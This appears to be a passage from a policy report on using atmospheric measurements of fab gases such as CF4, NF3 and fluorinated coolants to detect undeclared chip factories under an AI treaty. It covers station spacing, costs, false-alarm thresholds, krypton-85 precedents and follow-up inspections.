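Finding NF3 in the same plume as CF4 would rule out a smelter as the only source. However, a station would have to be within about 19 km of Fab 8 to detect its NF3 in a single reading, according to the dilution formula. Beyond that distance, failing to detect NF3 would not show that the CF4 came from a smelter.

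The fluorinated coolants that leak from a fab's tools are a more promising marker, because smelters and power lines don't release them. The table shows the three coolants that GlobalFoundries reported losing the most of at Fab 8, with enhancements calculated using the same formula.

| Coolant | Lost in 2024 (tonnes) | Enhancement at 100 km (ppt) |
|---|---|---|
| FC-3283 (perfluorotripropylamine) | 2.1 | 0.03 |
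| FC-40 | 1.5 | 0.02 |
| HFE-7500 | 0.8 | 0.015 |

The enhancements are small partly because the molecules are heavy, so one tonne of perfluorotripropylamine contains only about a sixth as many molecules as one tonne of CF4. But these compounds might be easier to detect than CF4 if their background levels are low enough. A 0.15 per cent error in measuring CF4 is 0.14 ppt, while a 5 per cent error for a gas with a background of 0.1 ppt would be only 0.005 ppt. A station would then have a threshold of 0.015 ppt and could detect FC-3283 from Fab 8 at a distance of about 200 km. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes an instrument that measures heavy molecules as well as the Medusa measures light ones.

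Little is also known about who else releases these coolants. Guo and colleagues found no reported Chinese emissions of several of the rarer perfluorocarbons, and left those gases out of their inventory. Other electronics plants and some data centres use fluorinated coolants, though an AI treaty would monitor the data centres anyway. A treaty body would need to survey these sources before it could treat a coolant as a sign of a fab. Keeping the list of measured compounds secret would make it harder for a covert operator to switch to a coolant that the stations don't measure.

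A few etching gases would be even more specific to chipmaking. Fab 8 released about 20 kg of methyl fluoride (HFC-41) and 3 kg of hexafluorobutadiene in 2024, and neither has much use outside chipmaking. But the formula gives an enhancement of only about 0.005 ppt at 100 km for methyl fluoride, and less than a tenth of that for hexafluorobutadiene. Fab 8 releases more HFC-23 than either, but refrigerant plants release it too. Methyl fluoride and hexafluorobutadiene would be most useful in a canister of air collected beside a suspected building, where they could help show that it contained a fab and not, say, a solar-cell factory.

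The timing of emissions is a weaker clue, because emissions from chipmaking may be seasonal even though fabs run all year. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Modeling of High Global Warming Potential Perfluorinated Greenhouse Gases*, found that SF6 emissions in south-eastern China peak in winter, probably because of high demand for electricity. C2F6 emissions there also peak in winter, and they think chipmaking may be the reason.

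### Industrial regions and empty ones

The test works best in a region with no declared sources, where σ_d is zero and any CF4 from within the region is suspicious. A station 100 km downwind would have a detection limit of 4.8 tonnes a year, based on the dilution formula for a single reading. This is 250 times lower than the threshold for China as a whole.

CF4 from other regions would still make the fab's emissions hard to pick out. An industrial area 500 km upwind that released 1,000 tonnes of CF4 a year could add several ppt to the air, many times more than the fab would. Analysts would have to wait for wind from a cleaner direction or use a second station upwind.

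Germany is somewhere between these extremes. *Characterization of German SF6 Emissions* estimates the country's 2023 emissions at 89 ± 15 tonnes, where the 15 is two standard deviations. If Germany's declarations were perfect, the test could therefore detect an undeclared source of about 15 tonnes a year. If analysts could measure Germany's CF4 equally well, they could detect a fab like Fab 8 running without abatement, but not one with its present equipment. They can't yet measure CF4 that well for Europe as a whole. Püschel and colleagues put the European Union's CF4 emissions at 250 ± 290 tonnes a year, so the uncertainty is larger than the estimate.

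Many regions with little industry also have few stations. Püschel and colleagues had no stations in South and South-East Asia, and estimated CF4 emissions there at 3,390 ± 1,260 tonnes a year. An extra source there would have to emit about 2,500 tonnes a year to be detected, twice the threshold in China. One of the paper's referees doubted that the team could separate the emissions of individual countries such as India, Canada and Russia using the existing measurements. Atmospheric measurements might therefore have almost no chance of detecting a fab in such a country, even with no smelter nearby.

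The prior used in an inversion can also hide a remote fab. An and colleagues distributed their prior for CF4 emissions across China according to how brightly each area was lit at night, then let the inversion scale each region's emissions up or down. A dark region starts with almost no emissions, so the inversion tends to attribute its gas to the nearest town. Emissions from the north-west still showed up, but those came to thousands of tonnes, and a fab's few tonnes would not have the same effect.

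A government choosing a site for an undeclared fab would probably prefer an industrial region. A remote fab would need its own power line, water supply and housing, which satellites could see. In an industrial park, the building would look ordinary, and the gas could have come from declared factories nearby.

A display factory would provide especially good cover. Like a fab, it has clean rooms, uses NF3 and needs abatement equipment, so a chip line next door could share its deliveries and exhaust stack. If the operator kept the display factory running, its emissions would hide the chip line's from a station downwind and from an infrared instrument at the fence. Inspectors would have to go inside to find the line, so the treaty would have to give them access to display factories too.

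## What a monitoring network built for this purpose could add

Stations about 270 km apart could detect a fab that releases as much CF4 as Fab 8, at least where the air is otherwise clean. A country the size of China would need about 130 stations, which an AI treaty could probably afford. If the fab destroyed 99 per cent of its CF4, the country would need about 180,000 stations, which no treaty could afford. A purpose-built network would therefore catch careless operators, but inspectors would need air samples from much closer to the building to catch a fab that destroys nearly all of its CF4.

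### Today's stations

A few dozen stations measure CF4, and fewer measure NF3. Püschel and colleagues used 52 stations for their global CF4 estimates, while studies of NF3 have relied on eight AGAGE stations or on nine in China. Some stations only fill flasks or canisters for later analysis. Nan and colleagues report that no station in Antarctica measures fluorinated gases continuously, and they shipped their own samples back to China by icebreaker.

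In *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* (July 2026), the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the protocol, listed ten places where a new station would fill a major gap. It gave priority to southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East, and central and southern South America. The other five are in Algeria, Mexico, Ecuador, Russia and Nigeria.

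The organisations that run the stations own the data and decide whether the public can see them. NASA, South Korea's National Research Foundation and other public agencies fund AGAGE, according to Inside Climate News' *Is China Emitting a Climate Super Pollutant*. AGAGE posts its readings online, but after the outlet's reporters asked about HFC-23 at Gosan, the readings for January 2021 to June 2022 disappeared from the website, and the scientists did not explain why. The data were preliminary, so there may have been an innocent reason. A treaty body would still need a legal right to receive readings soon after they are taken. When Gosan had HFC-23 data up to mid-2022, the latest published analysis stopped at 2019.

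A treaty body would also not control the funding of the existing networks. AGAGE and NOAA depend on public budgets, and much of the money comes from the United States, which would be a leading party to any AI treaty. The United States could weaken the monitoring of its own territory by cutting a science programme.

### New stations under the Montreal Protocol

Parties to the Montreal Protocol have been trying to fill the gaps since the CFC-11 case. They began with a trial on Bhola Island in Bangladesh, where the University of Dhaka collected air in flasks and the University of Bristol analysed it between 2023 and 2025. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Seventh* (2025) lists the practical lessons. A station needs a tower at least 30 metres high, reliable electricity, air conditioning and security, and the flasks have to clear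 customs.

The Ozone Secretariat now plans each station in stages. Computer simulations, which cost $13,000 to $26,000, first test which emissions a station at the site could detect. Staff then fill two flasks with air each week for about six months, then one every other day for two years. If the site proves suitable, it gets either daily flask sampling or an automated instrument that measures the air every two hours. The Secretariat expects a site to cost $1.08 million to $2.44 million over five years if it gets an instrument, and $0.55 million to $1.43 million if it stays with flasks.

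In June 2026 the protocol's fund for developing countries set aside $9.25 million for three pilot stations, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision taken by the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). It added $1.8 million to run three other stations, which are meant to be set up with a €4.5 million European Union grant that was still pending in July. The fund will pay running costs for no more than five years and has yet to decide what happens after that. It asked for project proposals to be submitted at its 102nd meeting, which should fall around mid-2028 if it keeps meeting twice a year.

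Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam have shown interest in hosting stations, but the parties adopted no decision on monitoring when they met in Kigali in November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat reported that they could not agree on matters such as operating arrangements for host countries. They had also discussed who would pay, share data and be liable.

Even if all these stations open, they will do little to reveal a fab. The protocol does not control any of the four main fab gases, so hosts would have no duty to measure them, although the same instruments can. The planners are also choosing sites to estimate emissions from whole regions. The Ozone Secretariat's undated slides, *Enhancing the atmospheric regional monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol*, describe a station within about 1,000 to 2,000 km of the source region as ideal. By the dilution formula, a single reading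 at 1,000 km could detect a CF4 source only if it released about 48 tonnes a year or more, five times what Fab 8 releases.

### How close together the stations would have to be

By the same formula, a station could detect Fab 8's CF4 from up to about 190 km away. In a square grid of stations, the point farthest from any station is the centre of a square, and its distance from the nearest station is the grid spacing divided by √2. The spacing must therefore be no more than 190 × √2, or about 270 km, to keep every possible site within range.

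The table repeats this calculation for a fab the size of Fab 8 with different levels of abatement. The last column gives the number of stations needed to cover 9.6 million square kilometres, the area of China.

| Abatement | CF4 released (tonnes a year) | Range (km) | Grid spacing (km) | Stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 520 | 740 | 18 |
| As reported by Fab 8 | 9.1 | 190 | 270 | 130 |
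| 90% of CF4 destroyed | 2.5 | 52 | 74 | 1,800 |
| 99% of CF4 destroyed | 0.25 | 5 | 7 | 180,000 |

If an operator cuts its release tenfold, the range at which a station can detect it also falls tenfold, and a network needs a hundred times as many stations to cover the same area. It therefore costs an operator much less to evade a larger network than it costs a treaty body to build one.

At the Secretariat's prices, 130 stations would cost about $140 million to $320 million over the first five years, and $15 million to $37 million a year after that. Contingency and United Nations overheads would add more than a third. The total is large for atmospheric science but small compared with the cost of a leading-edge fab, which is well over $10 billion.

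The network would need some time to detect the fab, because the wind has to carry the plume over a station. On a 270 km grid, a fab has on average 1.6 stations within range. If winds are evenly spread, as assumed earlier, each of these stations would be in the plume for about 12 days a year, so the network would have a usable reading on about one day in 20. That is fast enough to be useful, because a wafer spends roughly three months in an advanced fab and the gas starts to escape well before the first chips are finished.

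All these figures assume clean air. In eastern China, smelters and declared fabs could add far more CF4 than Fab 8's plume, which would be only 0.4 ppt at 190 km. A dense grid would include a station upwind of any suspected site, but emissions from a declared source between that station and the one downwind would look the same as a hidden fab's.

Simulations like those the Secretariat uses could show how much this matters before anyone builds a tower. Testing 130 sites this way, with a fab-sized source, would cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million.

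### Krypton-85, the closest precedent

Nuclear specialists have studied the same problem in more detail, with several studies calculating how many stations or samples it would take to find a secret reprocessing plant from its krypton-85. In *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, Schoeppner (2018) assumed that a plant releases at least 128 terabecquerels of the gas for every 8 kg of plutonium it extracts, which is the amount of plutonium the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) considers enough for a first bomb. A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays a second.

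Measurements around a plant at Karlsruhe in Germany support the assumption that the smallest detectable release grows in proportion to distance. According to Schoeppner, the smallest rate of plutonium separation that monitoring could reliably detect was 40 grams a week at 5 km and 1,000 grams a week at 130 km, a 25-fold increase over 26 times the distance. But at 60 km from a plant at Tokai in Japan, the smallest detectable rate was 6,300 grams a week, more than ten times what the Karlsruhe results would suggest. Local winds explain at least part of the difference. The 270 km spacing could be too wide by a similar factor in some places.

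Declared plants are the main obstacle to finding undeclared ones with krypton-85, as they are with CF4. Seven decades of reprocessing have left a high background in the air, and working plants add fresh plumes to it. In 2018, plumes from La Hague in France and Sellafield in Britain made a search of Europe virtually impossible. Schöppner, Walker and Glaser (2015) found that such plumes interfere with detection throughout the northern hemisphere. If all declared reprocessing stopped, the background would decay, and after 30 years a search would need only a tenth as many samples. The CF4 background will not decay like this because the gas lasts for 50,000 years.

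Researchers have generally rejected a fixed network for krypton-85. A release from a small plant fades into the background within a few hundred kilometres, so Schoeppner considered stations 300 km apart, close to the spacing for Fab 8. Covering Europe would take hundreds of stations, which Schoeppner judged too expensive. By comparison, 80 stations are enough to monitor the whole world for radioactive particles and gases from nuclear tests, because those substances have a low background. Those stations cost $1 million to $2 million each to build, so the price per station does not explain the difference. A treaty on AI chips might justify spending more if governments saw AI as a comparable threat.

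The alternative is to take air samples at random places. Each sample has a small chance of landing in the plume, and the number needed is:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − a / A)

- n is the number of samples.
- P is the desired probability of detection.
- a is the area over which the plume is detectable.
- A is the area of the whole search region.

A plant that separates one bomb's worth of plutonium a month has a detectable plume of about 23,000 square kilometres. In a region of 10 million square kilometres, the formula gives 1,000 samples for a 90 per cent chance of detection, or 33 a day for a month. Schoeppner estimates about 50 a day for a region where the background fluctuates moderately. Detecting a plant that takes a year to separate the same amount would require about 150 samples a day, because its plume is much smaller.

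The dilution formula implies that Fab 8's CF4 would be detectable over about 3,600 square kilometres. Finding a plume that size somewhere in China with 90 per cent probability would take about 6,100 samples, or 17 a day for a year, which two Medusas could analyse. Finding it within a month would take about 200 samples a day. If the fab destroyed 99 per cent of its CF4, inspectors would need about eight million samples in all.

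Random sampling is harder to evade than fixed stations. The operator of a reprocessing plant can hold back its gas until the forecast shows the wind blowing away from every station, but cannot time the release this way if inspectors choose where to sample that morning. This advantage is smaller for fabs, which run around the clock and have too much exhaust to store.

The IAEA published a detailed study of wide-area sampling in 1999, but it has not made krypton-85 searches routine. This is partly because its inspectors need approval from the Board of Governors to sample air over wide areas, and partly because of the cost. *Present and future potential of krypton-85 for the detection of clandestine reprocessing* (Schoeppner and Glaser, 2016) concluded that a feasible effort could only find plants separating at least a bomb's worth of plutonium a week. Two years later Schoeppner was more optimistic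 about slower plants, but still said a global search would be a large logistical effort. The method works better for confirming that a known plant has shut down, which takes only two or three stations downwind.

### Aircraft, canisters and satellites

Aircraft could collect many samples in a day. To cover ten Middle Eastern countries totalling 9.8 million square kilometres, Schoeppner proposes using three airports, with aircraft from each collecting about 17 samples a day. The aircraft would have to descend below 1 to 2 km for each sample, because gas from a recent release stays mostly below that height. Sampling CF4 takes less equipment than sampling krypton-85, because the usual krypton detectors need at least 200 litres of air and a Medusa needs only two. A small drone could therefore carry several bottles.

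Low flights over a country need its permission. During the Cold War, British bombers sampled air over the Soviet Union without permission, flying above 6 km. Samples from that height could help estimate the country's total plutonium production, but a fab's plume would be too dilute to detect there.

Embassies offer another way to sample inside a country. The United States once ran sampling equipment at its consulates. In the 1990s, Russia put detectors supplied by the CIA in its embassy in Pyongyang, probably to measure krypton-85 from North Korea's reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. In Schoeppner's modelling of a moderate rate of reprocessing, a detector in Pyongyang, about 100 km from the plant, could pick up the gas on 15 per cent of the days when the plant was releasing it, but detectors outside North Korea probably never would. Filling a canister at an embassy or consulate every day would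 be a cheap way to monitor the surrounding region for CF4.

Inspectors could also fill canisters whenever they visit declared fabs and data centres, or drive past a building that other evidence has made suspicious. As the fence-line estimates showed, a canister filled within a few hundred metres of a fab could reveal it even if it destroys 99 per cent of its CF4. The equipment is simple. Nan and colleagues used three-litre steel canisters that can store air for a long time. One of their 26 leaked, so inspectors should take duplicate samples. They should also send samples to more than one laboratory, as the IAEA does, because an accused government would question the result.

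Satellites cannot yet detect chip factories by their fluorinated gases. There appears to be no published case of one detecting a plume of CF4, NF3, C2F6 or SF6 from a single site. The Canadian satellite SCISAT measures CF4 and SF6, but it looks sideways through the atmosphere at sunrise and sunset. Its line of sight passes through hundreds of kilometres of air, mostly well above the layer that holds a fresh plume. Other satellites find single methane leaks, but even the most sensitive generally detect only leaks of about 100 kg an hour or more, while Fab 8 releases about 1 kg of CF4 an hour.

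### Measuring what declared fabs release

A treaty could reduce the uncertainty about declared fabs' emissions by requiring them to measure their exhaust. Schoeppner considers a stack monitor the best option for a known reprocessing plant, because it works whatever the wind direction. A similar instrument in a fab's stack would continuously record the fab's CF4 emissions, replacing estimates based on default emission factors.

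In the earlier example, ten declared fabs each release 9 ± 5 tonnes a year, with errors that all go in the same direction. If air measurements gave the region's total with a standard deviation of 7.5 tonnes, about as good as the German SF6 estimate, a test with a threshold of two standard deviations could detect an extra source only if it released more than about 100 tonnes a year. If stack measurements cut each fab's error to 10 per cent, that limit would fall to 23 tonnes a year, just low enough to detect a hidden fab of Fab 8's size with no abatement.

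In China as a whole, stack monitors would make almost no difference, because the error in the air measurements alone is about 600 tonnes. Research on krypton-85 also suggests modest gains. Schoeppner estimates that if reprocessing plants published their releases, a search in a region with a high background would still need about 90 per cent as many samples as it would without that information.

If a declared fab secretly added a production line, stack monitors might also detect the increase in its exhaust emissions. Chipmakers would probably object that the readings reveal trade secrets.

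### False alarms

A treaty body also has to decide how large an unexplained emission must be before it acts. Suppose it divides the world into 150 regions and tests each once a year. Suppose also that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. With a threshold of two standard deviations, a region with no undeclared emissions has a 2.3 per cent chance of exceeding it, so there would be about 3.4 false alarms a year. With a threshold of three, the chance falls to 0.135 per cent, and there would be about one false alarm every five years.

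The higher threshold also misses more real sources. The table shows the chance of detecting an undeclared fab in one year's test if the standard deviation is 5 tonnes. That is smaller than the standard deviation of any regional estimate described earlier, so the table is optimistic.

| Undeclared CF4 (tonnes a year) | Threshold of two (10 tonnes) | Threshold of three (15 tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1 (Fab 8 as reported) | 43% | 12% |
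| 15 | 84% | 50% |
| 25 (Fab 8 with no abatement) | 99.9% | 98% |

The choice makes little difference for a fab without abatement. For a fab like Fab 8, the average wait before the first alarm rises from just over two years to more than eight, and the fab could make a huge number of chips in that time.

If exactly one of the 150 regions contained a fab like Fab 8, about one in nine alarms at the lower threshold would come from that region, and the rest would be false. At the higher threshold, about one in three would come from that region. An alarm at either threshold would justify taking more samples, but not accusing a government.

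Requiring two failures in a row at the lower threshold would produce about 0.08 false alarms a year, fewer than a single test at the higher threshold. It would also catch Fab 8 in 18 per cent of two-year periods, compared with 12 per cent for the single test. This only works if errors are independent from one year to the next. But a mistake in the background or the weather model can recur every year, and errors in neighbouring regions are linked. A repeat test should therefore use different evidence, such as canister air samples from the suspected area.

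### Consent and follow-up

A station inside a country needs that country's consent. Sharing sites with the nuclear test-ban network, which will have 321 stations in nearly 90 countries, could cut the cost of a station by 20 to 30 per cent or more. But the host countries own those stations, and the test-ban organisation would have to carry out a legal review before anyone else could use one. Without consent, monitors would have to be outside the border, where they could detect a fab like Fab 8 only if it was within about 190 km. Most of the interior of China, Russia or the United States is farther away than that.

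The Montreal Protocol's fund requires a government that accepts a pilot station to commit to publishing the data, and to return the equipment if the station closes or stops sharing its readings. But losing an instrument worth less than a million dollars would not deter a government that was hiding a fab. An AI treaty could instead make hosting stations a condition of membership and treat a long, unexplained gap in the data as grounds for an inspection.

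Monitoring also achieves little if nobody can follow it up, as the protocol's experience with HFC-23 shows. Air measurements put world emissions in 2023 at about 14,200 tonnes, according to the Ozone Secretariat, while the protocol's technical experts could account for only 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes from known industrial sources. The difference is larger than the world's entire NF3 emissions. The discrepancy with official reports appeared after 2014. In November 2026 the parties responded by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis, but the discrepancy has not led to compulsory inspections.

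Nuclear treaties differ in how easily a suspicion can lead to an inspection. Agreements called Additional Protocols make it politically much easier for the IAEA to investigate a suspected undeclared site, and Baker finds no known major failure of that system. The test-ban treaty's sensors are already operating, but the inspections it would allow of events they detect cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. Baker recommends that AI treaties start with a limited verification system whose legal powers can expand quickly when governments are ready.

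For fab gases, those powers could increase in steps. After a high reading, inspectors would take another sample at the same place the next day, then check satellite images of the area upwind and fill canisters with air near any suspicious buildings. They would ask to enter a building only if the evidence pointed to it. The treaty would have to grant access for the early steps too, because a government that can keep inspectors off its roads can stop them from identifying the building.
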